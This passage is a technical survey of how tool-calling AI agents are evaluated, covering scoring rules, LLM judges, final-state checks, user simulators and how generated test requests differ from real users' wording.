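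The published illustration, the support ticket with a status of 302, suggests that this may have happened. Without an example, the agent sends the status and priority as numbers and puts the email address in a "requester" field that the tool doesn't have. With an example, it puts the address in the right field and sends "302" and "16" as text. The paper counts text as the correct type, although numbers would be the natural choice for a priority scale. The second call also changes the address from hy@wd.net to hy@wdy.net. This may be a misprint, but if the agent made the change, the call that the paper presents as an improvement contains a wrong value.

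Some of the gain is surely real. The correct field names belong to the software, and a good description should make them clear. To separate the real gain from leakage, a tester could have a developer write the examples from the software's documentation, without seeing any test cases. If the error-free rate stayed near 76%, leakage would be a minor concern. Sending the calls to the live system would also show whether it accepts numbers, text or both.

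### Exact matches and lists of accepted values

Most scoring disputes concern parameter values. *Agent Seer* classifies each call with faulty parameters by its worst problem, which was an inaccurate value in 223 of 360 cases. The score therefore depends heavily on how the scoring rule compares values.

The simplest rule is exact match, which requires the agent's value to be identical to the expected one. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects any other way of writing a correct value and may reject a call that omits an optional one. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) describes both problems in a small model for phones. The model sometimes rewords the text of a message or a map search. When making a phone call, it sends the number but leaves out an optional setting called `dial_call`. The paper describes this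 as harmless because the phone would do the same thing. But some of the expected calls set `dial_call` to true and others to false, so leaving it out can't be equivalent to both unless the phone ignores the setting.

A list of accepted values solves part of the problem. Checking a call against the list still takes little compute and gives consistent results, and anyone can see why a call passed. The list works if people can think of every reasonable form in advance, as they might for the name of a city, but the Miami case shows how easily they miss one. Someone has to check the list again whenever a tester rewords a request.

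The expected value may also be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each tool call, found such errors in ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversation entries with expected calls. GPT-5 compared each expected call with its conversation, and a person reviewed the corrections it suggested. This is much faster than having people read everything, but nobody reviewed the entries GPT-5 approved, so any errors it missed are still there.

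### Matching by meaning

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest replacing exact match with semantic similarity. One way to measure this is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rule accepts a value if its embedding is close enough to that of the expected value, so it would probably accept "Miami, FL". The threshold is hard to choose because texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings and opposite meanings. For example, "Printer offline" and "Printer online" share a topic, but only one of them describes the user's problem.

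As an example of a better approach, they cite Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ComplexFuncBench*, whose benchmark of travel bookings does use embeddings, but only to pair each of the agent's calls with the expected call it most resembles. It then accepts the agent's call if any of three checks succeeds:

- The two calls are identical.
- Both calls get the same reply from the software.
- GPT-4o decides that they mean the same thing, as with "NY" and "New York".

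Comparing replies works well for optional values. If a hotel search assumes one adult by default, a search that specifies one adult and one that omits the number return the same hotels. But two very different searches can both return "no results", and a rule that compares only the replies would treat them as equivalent. Comparing replies also fails for ticket creation if each new ticket gets its own number, because even two identical calls would produce different replies.

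### LLM judges

An LLM judge can accept "Miami, FL" without a list or a similarity threshold, and it can assess the agent's message to the user. But judges rely heavily on the answer key. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judges that rate one parameter value at a time. The judges were much less likely to accept a correct value if the user hadn't mentioned it. They accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the conversation, even though they could read the defaults in the tool description.

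The team then gave four of the judges a note stating the expected value and its source, and swapped the correct value in the note for a wrong one. On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. A judge is therefore a poor safeguard against errors in the structured test case. In the flight example, where the answer key wrongly listed 1628, a judge given the key might well have also rejected the correct answer of $708.

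Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference value can also lead a judge to reject an equally good alternative. Their largest judge had 27 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may be more independent of the reference.

Ma and colleagues improved the judges by having a second model read the whole conversation and write down the expected value before the judge rated the agent's. The second model didn't see the agent's value, so that value couldn't influence its answer. In one test, the team hid the source of the correct value from the judges but left a wrong value in view. The judges rated a correct value above a wrong one only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. When given the second model's expected value, they did so at least 98% of the time.

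Judges can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which uses an LLM judge, and the model's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with the 4.7 points expected if every verdict were independent and random, with a 69.4% chance of a pass (the average score). Some of the variation came from the agent, which attempted the tasks afresh each time. But the judge also wrote new criteria for every task in every run, so identical work could pass one time and fail another. A tester can remove this source of variation by writing the criteria once and reusing them.

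### Checking the final state

While the rules so far mostly check the calls themselves, a final-state rule checks what the calls changed, for example by comparing the ticket database after the request with its expected state. The agent can then use any sequence of calls that produces the right result. The test still passes if the agent creates a ticket with the wrong priority and immediately corrects it.

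An agent can pass by doing nothing if the expected result is an unchanged database, as with the two orders that nobody returned. The comparison may also cover details that don't matter. The Berkeley leaderboard checks both calls and the final state of a simulated system. Vaghasiya and colleagues looked at 25 failures in its multi-turn tasks and found that 20 were mismatches in the final state. Some were real errors, but others involved punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

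The program that compares the states can also be faulty. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution in it, but doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This is harmless in the benchmark's own program, which reads the database only once. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used a separate program that scored each conversation again after it had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the program compared the reference solution with itself and would have passed an agent that only said goodbye on the database check.

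Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded tool calls from 4,320 conversations on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the order of the agents changed:

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was slightly ahead in the original scores, but after the correction it was clearly behind two of the Qwen models. The gap between those two is small enough to be due to chance. Even the corrected scores may be too high, because τ-bench also checks whether the agent's message contains certain text, and this check accepts a required number inside a longer one. If the right total were 708, an agent that wrote 7080 would still pass this check.

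No type of scoring rule is clearly the most reliable. In the expert review by Vaghasiya and colleagues, the two benchmarks with LLM judges gave the wrong verdict in 13.5% and 30.5% of cases. The error rate was 9.8% for τ²-bench, which mainly checks the final database, and 20.0% for the Berkeley leaderboard. These figures don't rank the rules, because the benchmarks had different tasks and not all used the same agent, but they show that LLM judges and other rules can both give many wrong verdicts.

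### Scoring the subject of the printer ticket

Suppose the expected subject of the printer ticket is "Printer offline", and the tester's list of accepted values also includes "Printer is offline". The table shows how each rule would probably treat two acceptable subjects and one incorrect subject.

| Rule | "Printer is offline" | "Office printer not responding" | "Printer online" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
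| Exact match | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| List of accepted values | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Embedding similarity | Probably accepts | Depends on the threshold | May well accept |
| LLM judge | Accepts | Probably accepts | Probably rejects |
| Final state, compared exactly | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Checking the final state doesn't help score the ticket's subject because the database stores the same text that the agent sent. It can show whether there is exactly one new ticket, though. If an agent created the right ticket twice, a rule that checked only for a correct call might miss the duplicate.

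The best solution is still to compare the priority, the date, and the number of new tickets exactly, and leave only the subject to an LLM judge. The tester can give the judge the user's message and ask whether the subject describes a printer that isn't working, so that the judge doesn't treat "Printer offline" as the only correct answer.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on this principle. Its judge assesses only what the fixed checks can't cover, and it can't overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, it failed work that the experts accepted. Such errors are easier to find than false passes because testers usually look at failures first. The result comes from the team's own tasks, so the method may do less well elsewhere.

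The scoring rule is also worth testing before any agent is tested. Chen recommends trying it on a reference solution and an acceptable variant, which should pass, and on an agent that does nothing, which should fail. Chen's full set of checks found 54 of 57 faults planted in scoring programs, but it missed the problem with numbers inside longer numbers because none of the examples was almost right. For the printer ticket, the tester could therefore add a call with the subject "Printer online" and another with the deadline a week late. If either passes, the rule needs fixing.

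## How generated requests differ from what people say

An agent can pass a test that has sound requests and a fair scoring rule but still disappoint users who ask for different things or phrase their requests differently. Researchers training question-answering systems ran into this problem about ten years ago because they also had to turn structured records into sentences.

### Sentences from a grammar

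A *semantic parser* is a program that translates a question into a formal database query, much as an agent translates a request into a tool call. Training one takes questions paired with the right queries, but a new database has no users yet, so there are no questions to learn from. Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, therefore started with the queries. Their method, Overnight, has four steps:

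1. The person building the parser writes a short phrase for each property in the database, such as "publication date". This takes about half an hour.
2. A grammar combines the phrases into queries and writes a clumsy but accurate sentence for each, the *canonical utterance*. One example is "article that has the largest publication date".
3. Over about five hours, crowd workers paraphrase these sentences. The example becomes "what is the newest published article?"
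4. The parser learns from the paraphrases and their queries.

The query plays the same role here as the structured test case in an agent test. The grammar also covers every operation the parser should handle, which a collection of existing questions may not. WebQuestions, an older dataset, has no questions with numeric answers, so a parser trained on it can't learn to answer them.

Besides swapping synonyms, the workers shortened phrases, such as changing "parent of alice whose gender is female" to "mother of alice". But shortening can change the meaning. One paraphrase turned homes that allow cats and dogs into homes that allow pets, which could include birds too. When Wang and colleagues checked 20 examples from each of their seven subject areas, 17% were inaccurate. In an agent test, errors like these would count against the agent.

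The instructions workers receive affect the accuracy and variety of what they write. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, collected 200 paraphrases under each of 13 set-ups, four of which appear below. The novelty score measures how many of a paraphrase's word sequences differ from the original's.

| What workers saw | Correct paraphrases | Novelty score |
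|---|---|---|
| Examples that change both words and sentence structure | 74% | 68 |
| Examples that change only words | 90% | 55 |
| No examples | 84% | 63 |
| Another worker's paraphrase instead of the original | 68% | 74 |

The more the wording varied, the more often the meaning changed. Paying workers a bonus for novel paraphrases made no clear difference. Novel wording can also be unnatural. One worker turned "How long has EECS 280 been offered for?", a question about a university course, into "EECS 280 has been in the course listings how many years?" When the team showed workers the answer to each question, 2.5% of the paraphrases wrongly included it.

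### Wrong cases and wrong wording

Parsers trained with Overnight do much worse on real questions than parsers trained on real ones. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, traced this to two separate causes. In the notation of this report, with *z* for the case and *x* for the utterance, the probability of meeting a given pair is

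*p*(*x*, *z*) = *p*(*z*) × *p*(*x* | *z*).

The first factor is how often the case comes up, and the second is how likely people are to word it that way. A generator may produce cases that users rarely bring up, or produce the right cases but word them as no user would.

Herzig and Berant measured the first problem by comparing Overnight's queries with two sets of real questions, one about US geography and one about academic papers. The table gives the results for geography.

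| Feature of the query | Real questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, as in "state with no rivers" | 1% | 55% |
| Two conditions at once | 19% | 80% |
| A maximum, as in "the longest river" | 27% | 14% |
| Counting | 10% | 2% |

They also read 100 of the generated geography examples and judged 31% of them unlikely to come up in practice. A query about academic papers shows the same problem. It asks for the sum of the publication years of all papers on semantic parsing, which is valid because years are numbers that a database can add, but nobody would want the answer.

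The grammar also missed many of the questions people ask. With 4,480 queries, about as many as workers could reasonably paraphrase, it covered the forms of only 77% of the real geography questions. Covering 94% would have taken about two million queries. The parser answered 79% of the real questions whose form it had seen in training, but only 11% of the rest.

API tests can go wrong in the same way. Giving equal weight to tickets with only the mandatory fields and tickets with every field is sensible for testing software, but most users probably fill in only a few fields. One of IBM's support tickets has a status code of 302, which a user is as unlikely to ask for as a sum of publication years.

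To isolate the second problem, Herzig and Berant kept the real queries and changed only the wording. They produced the canonical utterance for each real question, then had twelve graduate students paraphrase it, explicitly telling them to make the result very different from the original. They trained one parser on the real questions and another on the paraphrases, and tested both on real questions.

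| Training questions | Accuracy, geography | Accuracy, academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Real wording | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Paraphrased wording | 77.7% | 73.5% |

The wording alone therefore accounted for losses of 8.6 and 9.9 percentage points, even with careful writers. In the team's own run of Overnight, a crowd worker wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", where the real question was "What is the longest river in California?" The paraphrase is correct, but it keeps "traverses" and "largest length" from the sentence the grammar generated.

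These numbers don't carry over to agent tests. They show what happens when a parser learns from stilted sentences and then meets natural ones, whereas an LLM agent has read a great deal of natural language before the test begins. Even in this experiment, the loss was larger (13.3 and 11.0 points) when the parsers used an older and weaker way of representing words. The analysis itself does carry over. Let *A*ₜ(*z*) be the agent's pass rate on the test's wording of case *z*, and *A*ᵤ(*z*) its pass rate on users' own wording. Let *p*ₜ(*z*) and *p*ᵤ(*z*) be how often the case comes up in the test and in real use. Then

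test score − real success rate = Σ [*p*ₜ(*z*) − *p*ᵤ(*z*)] *A*ₜ(*z*) + Σ *p*ᵤ(*z*) [*A*ₜ(*z*) − *A*ᵤ(*z*)],

where both sums run over all cases. The first sum is the error from testing the wrong mix of cases, and the second is the error from wording them wrongly. The two can cancel out, as in this invented example for the ticketing tool:

| Type of ticket | Share of tests | Share of real requests | Pass rate, test wording | Pass rate, users' wording |
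|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mandatory values | 50% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| All five values | 50% | 10% | 75% | 65% |

The test score of 85% is close to the real success rate of 83% only because two errors nearly cancel. The test has too many difficult tickets, which lowers the score by 8 points, and its wording is too easy, which raises it by 10. Correcting only the mix of tickets would raise the score to 93%, 10 points above the real rate.

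If people already use the system, a tester can avoid most of the wording problem by starting with their messages. In Herzig and Berant's method, a model finds the canonical utterances closest to a real question, and a worker picks the one with the same meaning or rejects them all, without writing anything. This matched 89% of the real training questions to a query. Parsers trained on the result averaged 70.6% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for Overnight and 84.9% for parsers trained on the original data. For the ticketing tool, a worker might see the message "can someone look at the printer before Friday" and choose the matching structured test case. But messages that match no case drop out of the test, and they may well be the ones an agent would find hardest.

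### Showing the task instead of describing it

A new tool has no user messages yet, so someone has to write them. But writers tend to reuse the words in front of them, as the crowd worker did with "traverses". The graduate students' results suggest that asking for very different wording doesn't fully solve the problem. One way to avoid it is to show writers the task without words.

*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), a paper on natural language generation (NLG), reports that when people write restaurant descriptions, those who see the entry "child-friendly[yes]" in a list tend to write "child-friendly", while those who see an icon of a child use a wider range of phrases, such as "good for kids". According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), texts written from pictures were also less similar to the underlying record, and human raters found them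 significantly more natural and more informative.

Both works acknowledge that pictures can express only fairly simple meanings. An icon can stand for a restaurant that welcomes children, but it is hard to draw "priority 3" or "unless the technician is on holiday". Pictures can also be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people wrote varied sentences from drawings, but the sentences didn't all mean exactly the same thing.

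In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) used videos to study how people give instructions to robots. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction.) Fifty people watched demonstrations of 15 tasks, such as putting objects into bins, and wrote the instructions they would give another person, 750 in total. They never saw the tasks' official wording and could use any format.

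Xu and Wu broke each task into single movements, each with an action, an object and a destination. They then measured how much of this the instructions contained:

| Measure | One movement | Three or more movements |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Actions, objects and destinations mentioned in any way | 95% | 74% |
| Actions, objects and destinations named directly | 89% | 27% |
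| Movements described separately | 100% | 21% |

People look for a shortcut instead of describing each movement in turn, which would take about 27 words for three movements. To have four objects sorted into two bins, someone might say "I want the objects sorted by color" and leave the listener to work out the individual movements. But a generator that has to mention every value produces requests that get longer with every field.

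People take such shortcuts only when the task allows it. Participants were more likely to list the movements if they had little in common. The fields of a printer ticket also have little in common, so users may well state them separately or leave some out. But a user who wants to close six tickets about the same printer would probably say "close all the printer tickets", and few generators would write that from a list of six ticket numbers.

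To measure how these habits affect performance, Xu and Wu had a language model write different versions of the instructions for 120 robot tasks. The best of three robot models succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction stated everything. Describing objects by their surroundings, such as "the bin on the left", lowered this only to 35.2%. Leaving out the objects and destinations lowered it to 26.9%, and stating only the purpose lowered it to 22.8%. These robot models were trained on short, repetitive commands, so an LLM agent should cope better with all these versions. Still, it makes sense that looking something up is easier for an agent than guessing what the user never mentioned.

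A tester could use the same approach for the printer ticket by showing people a video of a printer with an error light and a calendar with a Friday deadline, then asking what they would write to the helpdesk. But the tester would no longer control what the requests contain. Some people may forget the deadline, so the tester would have to read every message and update its structured test case to match.

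### What coding requests leave out

Developers now give coding agents large numbers of requests, so researchers can compare real requests with benchmark ones. SWE-bench, the main family of benchmarks, gives the agent a problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is gone. The reports are detailed because people wrote them for other programmers, who might read them weeks later.

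In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang used patterns from real developers' interactions to rewrite issue reports as messages to an assistant. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out that these rewrites change several properties of a request at once. If the agent's score falls, the cause could be the casual wording or missing information about what the code should do. *RealSWE* changes these properties one at a time.

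Kim and colleagues first compared 1,229 benchmark problems with 718 opening messages from real sessions with coding agents, keeping only messages that asked for a bug fix or a new feature. In 88% of the real messages, the user only stated the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark problems were this sparse. The real messages were also more casual in style, with 87% classed as casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

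The team then wrote several versions of 381 benchmark problems, keeping the code and tests the same. When the mix of versions matched what real users write, all seven models they tested did worse, by an average of 6.4 percentage points (9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features). To find the cause, they removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models again. The table gives the results for bug fixes.

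| Change to the request | Average effect on bug fixes |
|---|---|
| Casual style, same information | 0.0 points |
| Also without extra details, software versions and steps to reproduce the bug | −1.8 points |
| Also without the desired behaviour | −8.0 points |
| All of these changes together | −9.8 points |

Almost the whole drop occurs because users say what is going wrong but not what should happen instead. The drop is smaller for new features, probably because users already describe what they want when they request one. For these requests, adding the reason for wanting the feature helped most, by 3.4 points on average.

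This also explains why experiments on realistic wording can produce such different results. Making requests casual while keeping all the information may have no measurable effect, but shortening them as well may cause a large drop that researchers attribute to style. Length alone is also a poor guide, since adding the desired behaviour to a bare problem statement helped by 3.8 to 6.1 points more than adding miscellaneous details did.

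Scoring is less of a problem here than in the experiment by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, where correct calls failed because nobody had updated the accepted values. RealSWE's tests run the finished code, so casual wording doesn't make a correct solution look wrong, but removing information can. If a user writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it", an agent could reasonably make the program return an empty result or show an error message, but the tests may accept only one. The shorter request enlarges *I*(*x*), the set of acceptable responses, while the scoring rule stays the same. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from agents that fixed the bug in a different but sensible way.

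The agents also had to work from a single message, whereas in practice a user can point out a wrong fix and an agent can ask questions before it starts. The result for style is also limited, because GPT-5.4 wrote the casual versions and kept all code and error messages intact. Real messages may contain typos and half-finished sentences that a language model wouldn't produce. Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

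Realistic requests can both lower scores and change which model looks best. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. For someone choosing between models, a change in ranking matters more than a drop of a few points that affects all of them.

A tester who wants realistic printer tickets should find out what users leave out before making the requests sound casual. A message that starts with "hey" but includes every field is probably about as easy for the agent to understand as a formal one.

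### Simulated users and real people

In a longer conversation, users can supply missing information when the agent asks for it. Many benchmarks rely on user simulators because hiring people for every test would be slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely such simulators resemble people. They had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The table compares people with two of the simulators, GPT-4o and UserLM-8B, which was trained specifically to imitate users.

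| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

Zhou and colleagues describe a simulated customer who opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and the order date. A real customer would typically say "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When something goes wrong, people complain ("This is ridiculous"), whereas simulators tend to politely suggest an alternative.

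The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the test too easy by volunteering information and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. This is probably part of the explanation, but people may also have strayed from their instructions. For example, a participant who accepts a different flight from the one in the script leaves the database in the wrong state, even if the agent did everything the participant asked. The ratings fit this explanation, since participants considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful.

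Real customers may differ from simulators even more than these participants did. The participants played a role and read a written description of the task first, so, like Overnight's crowd workers, they already had the facts and the wording. A customer with a real problem may have to search for the order number and may not know the airline's name for their type of ticket.

To summarize the differences, the team calculated an index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores: four for how users behave, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for how users rate the agent. For each measure of behaviour, with a value of *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score is

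200 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give a score of 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

The index gives style the same weight as the information users provide. If tool-using agents are like the coding agents in RealSWE, a simulator that is too polite does less harm than one that reveals everything in its first message. The separate scores are therefore worth checking. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, got 86.6 for information but only 45.1 for style, so its overall score may understate how well it can substitute for users.

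Asking a simulator to behave more like a person may not work. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their findings. Some features of its messages became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

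### Hard wording or hard tasks?

Agents score very low on two recent benchmarks that imitate real users, but much of the difficulty comes from causes other than an inability to understand ordinary people.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations with four tasks each. The situations were based on real user logs, and language models wrote the first drafts of the conversations. When experts checked a sample of the data, only 62% was good enough, mainly because the conversations were too well organized. For example, after asking about the weather in Beijing, the simulated user asked "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts changed this to "How about Shanghai?" The data went through four rounds of corrections, and nine people worked on the dataset for a month.

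None of the 57 models, which are now well out of date, completed more than 15% of the conversations. A conversation counts as complete only if all four tasks are right. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61.0% of the individual tasks right. If its errors were independent, it would complete 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of the conversations, and it actually completed 14.5%. GPT-5 got 49.1% of the tasks right and completed 5.9% of the conversations, close to the 5.8% that the same calculation gives. Most of the gap between the task and conversation scores therefore comes from requiring all four tasks to be right.

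Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 78% of the first tasks in a conversation right but only 50% of the fourth. Wording is probably part of the reason, because later requests often leave out something mentioned earlier, as "How about Shanghai?" does. But the conversation is also longer by then, and the model may be repeating its earlier behaviour, such as calling a tool when the user only wants to chat. Tasks with several tool calls were also harder, and the model got 40% of them right, compared with 57% of those with one.

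Yu and colleagues argue that the real challenge is how users behave, not how complex the tasks are. Their results don't separate the two, because each task appears in only one wording. The experts' corrections would allow a better test because they come in pairs, such as the tidy and natural versions of the question about Shanghai. Running the same agent on both versions would show how much the natural wording hurts its performance.

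RUT-Bench, from *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does include such comparisons. It has 234 tasks, each with an ideal user and six users who are difficult in different ways, which makes 1,638 tests. The best of 19 models, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 37.3% of the tests. The table gives the average for the five strongest commercial models tested.

| How the user behaves | Success rate | Difference from the ideal user |
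|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% | |
| Switches between goals | 39.3% | −3.6 points |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% | −4.8 points |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% | −7.0 points |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% | −9.2 points |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% | −11.1 points |
| Leaves out essential information | 23.5% | −19.4 points |

Even with ideal users, these models failed 57% of the time, so most of the difficulty comes from the tasks and the scoring. An average task needs about six tool calls. The agent fails if it leaves out a required call or makes calls in a forbidden order, even if the final result is correct. The most common error in the four models Yang and colleagues examined was using tools in the wrong order, such as changing a record without looking it up first. This error can be serious, but it has little to do with understanding the user.

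Among RUT-Bench's difficult users, as in RealSWE, missing information affects scores much more than a rude tone does. But the mix of users isn't realistic. Six out of seven are difficult, compared with 22.6% in a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations that GPT-5.4 classified. Overnight's surplus of negations is the same kind of error. If 22.6% of RUT-Bench's users were difficult, with each type equally common, GPT-5.4 would score about 42% instead of 37.3%. Even if all the difficult users left out essential information, it would score just under 40%.

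Some of the drop may also come from keeping the expected outcome the same for all seven users. If a user sets contradictory conditions or leaves out a value that the agent can't find elsewhere, the agent should ask. It then can't reach the expected outcome unless the simulated user can answer, and the user's messages in RUT-Bench appear to be written in advance. Yang and colleagues criticize models for stopping to wait for clarification instead of working out what the user wants, but that criticism is fair only when the answer is in the conversation or the database.

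## Checking that an utterance is a valid test

Before blaming an agent for a failed test, a tester has to know that the utterance was valid. It should have the same meaning as the structured test case (faithfulness), sound like something a user would say (realism), and have only one correct response, apart from harmless differences in wording. An utterance can meet two of these conditions and fail the third, as these versions of the printer ticket show. The expected deadline is always Friday 11 December 2026, and the user writes on Monday 7 December unless the table gives another day.

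| Utterance | Faithful? | Realistic? | One correct response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Create a ticket with subject 'Printer offline', priority 3 and due_by 2026-12-11." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The printer's offline. Can you open a high-priority ticket to have it fixed by Friday of next week?" | No | Yes | Yes, but not the expected one |
| "The printer's offline. Can you open a high-priority ticket to have it fixed by Friday?", sent on Friday 4 December | Yes, if "Friday" means the 11th | Yes | No, because it could also mean the same day |

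A single quality score would hide which of these problems an utterance has, and each needs a different repair.

### Does the utterance say what the case says?

The IBM framework uses an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-405B, to answer this question. Given the API specification, the values in the case, the utterance and some rated examples, the judge rates the utterance from 1 to 5 on accuracy (whether the values are all there and correct) and fluency (how human the sentence sounds).

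Bandlamudi and colleagues compared the judge with people on 15% of "the test set" and report 89% agreement for accuracy and 93% for fluency. They don't say whether the test set is the 78 examples they held back when fine-tuning the small generator, which would make 15% about 12 utterances, or all 747 test cases, which would make it 112. It is probably the larger set, because 12 yes-or-no comparisons can't produce 89% or 93%, while 100 and 104 matches out of 112 round to those figures. Even with 112 utterances, the true agreement on accuracy could be from about 82% to 94%.

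A judge can also agree with people often yet rarely catch errors. The team's accuracy filter kept 629 of the 747 cases, or 84%. If people would have accepted the same share, a judge that approved every utterance would agree with them 84% of the time, only five points below the reported figure. The share of faulty utterances the judge catches would be a more useful measure. A tester can measure this by planting errors, for example by deleting one value from each of 50 good utterances and changing one value in each of another 50, then counting how many the judge marks down.

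Llama-3.1-405B was also one of the two agents in the experiment, so the filter could have favoured it by removing requests that it misreads. It still did worse than Mistral-Large, but a tester can avoid this possible bias by using a judge that isn't also an agent in the test.

If the judge gives the whole utterance a single rating, it's unclear how many values can be missing from an utterance that scores 4. It's safer to ask about each parameter separately and have the judge quote the words that express it. For the colleague's request, those would be "the printer's offline", "high-priority" and "by Friday". If the judge can't quote anything for the deadline, the utterance probably doesn't contain one.

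TAI3 also has a language model check each rewording against the original intent, but this check can miss ambiguity, as with the travel requests. Feng and colleagues correctly argue that checking a stated intent is easier than inferring it from the request, but the agent has to infer it.

### The round trip

In a *round trip*, a second model reads only what the agent will read and writes the call, which the tester compares with the expected one. The idea predates tool-using agents, and *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) used it to filter training data for question-answering systems. A model wrote a question for a known answer, and the question stayed in the data only if a model that read it gave the same answer. Systems trained on the filtered questions did better than systems trained on unfiltered ones.

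*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of this round trip to make training data for tool use. It chooses which tools a request should need, has a model write the request, and then has a model write the complete calls from that request. Because only the tool names exist at the start, comparing them with the calls can catch a request that leads to the wrong tool, but not one that states the wrong deadline. A tester who starts from a complete structured test case can check both the tool and the deadline.

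Filtering with a second model removes hard utterances along with wrong ones, because the model may fail on either. Suppose a tester has 1,000 valid utterances, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The agent would pass all the easy ones and fail 40 of the hard ones, so its true failure rate is 4%. The second model recovers the call from every easy utterance and half of the hard ones, which leaves 900 after filtering. If the two models' mistakes on the hard utterances are unrelated, about 20 of the agent's failures remain, and its failure rate appears to be 2.2%. If the second model fails on all 40 utterances that the agent fails on, the rate appears to be zero, which is why the agent itself is the worst choice of second model.

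Recovery depends on the size of the collection being searched as well as the wording of the request. *Re-Invoke* (2024), a method for finding the right tool in a large collection, generates requests from each tool's documentation and checks whether searching with each request finds the original tool. This check succeeded less often in larger collections, mainly because of their size. A request that fails among thousands of tools might pass among ten.

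Zeng and colleagues warn that filtering alone tends to leave short requests, simple schemas and overly explicit wording. ToolLoop therefore first tries to repair a faulty example by giving the model the exact errors and up to three more attempts, and discards only what still fails. A four-billion-parameter model trained on 11,000 ToolLoop examples scored 86.4% on the Berkeley leaderboard, compared with 83.1% for one trained on 60,000 examples from APIGen, an older system that filters. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so repair may not be the reason for the higher score.

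Repairing an utterance is riskier for tests than for training data. The quickest way to make a request recoverable is to state the missing value, so a repair may change "high-priority" to "priority 3". The repaired utterance then passes the round trip because it reveals the expected call.

A successful round trip doesn't prove that an utterance is faithful either. A list of parameters will nearly always pass, and two mistakes can cancel out, as with the model that turned 3 into "low priority" and back. Checks run by ordinary programs have the same weakness. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written rules, traced some wrong reference answers to errors that also affected the replay of those answers, so the replay couldn't reveal them.

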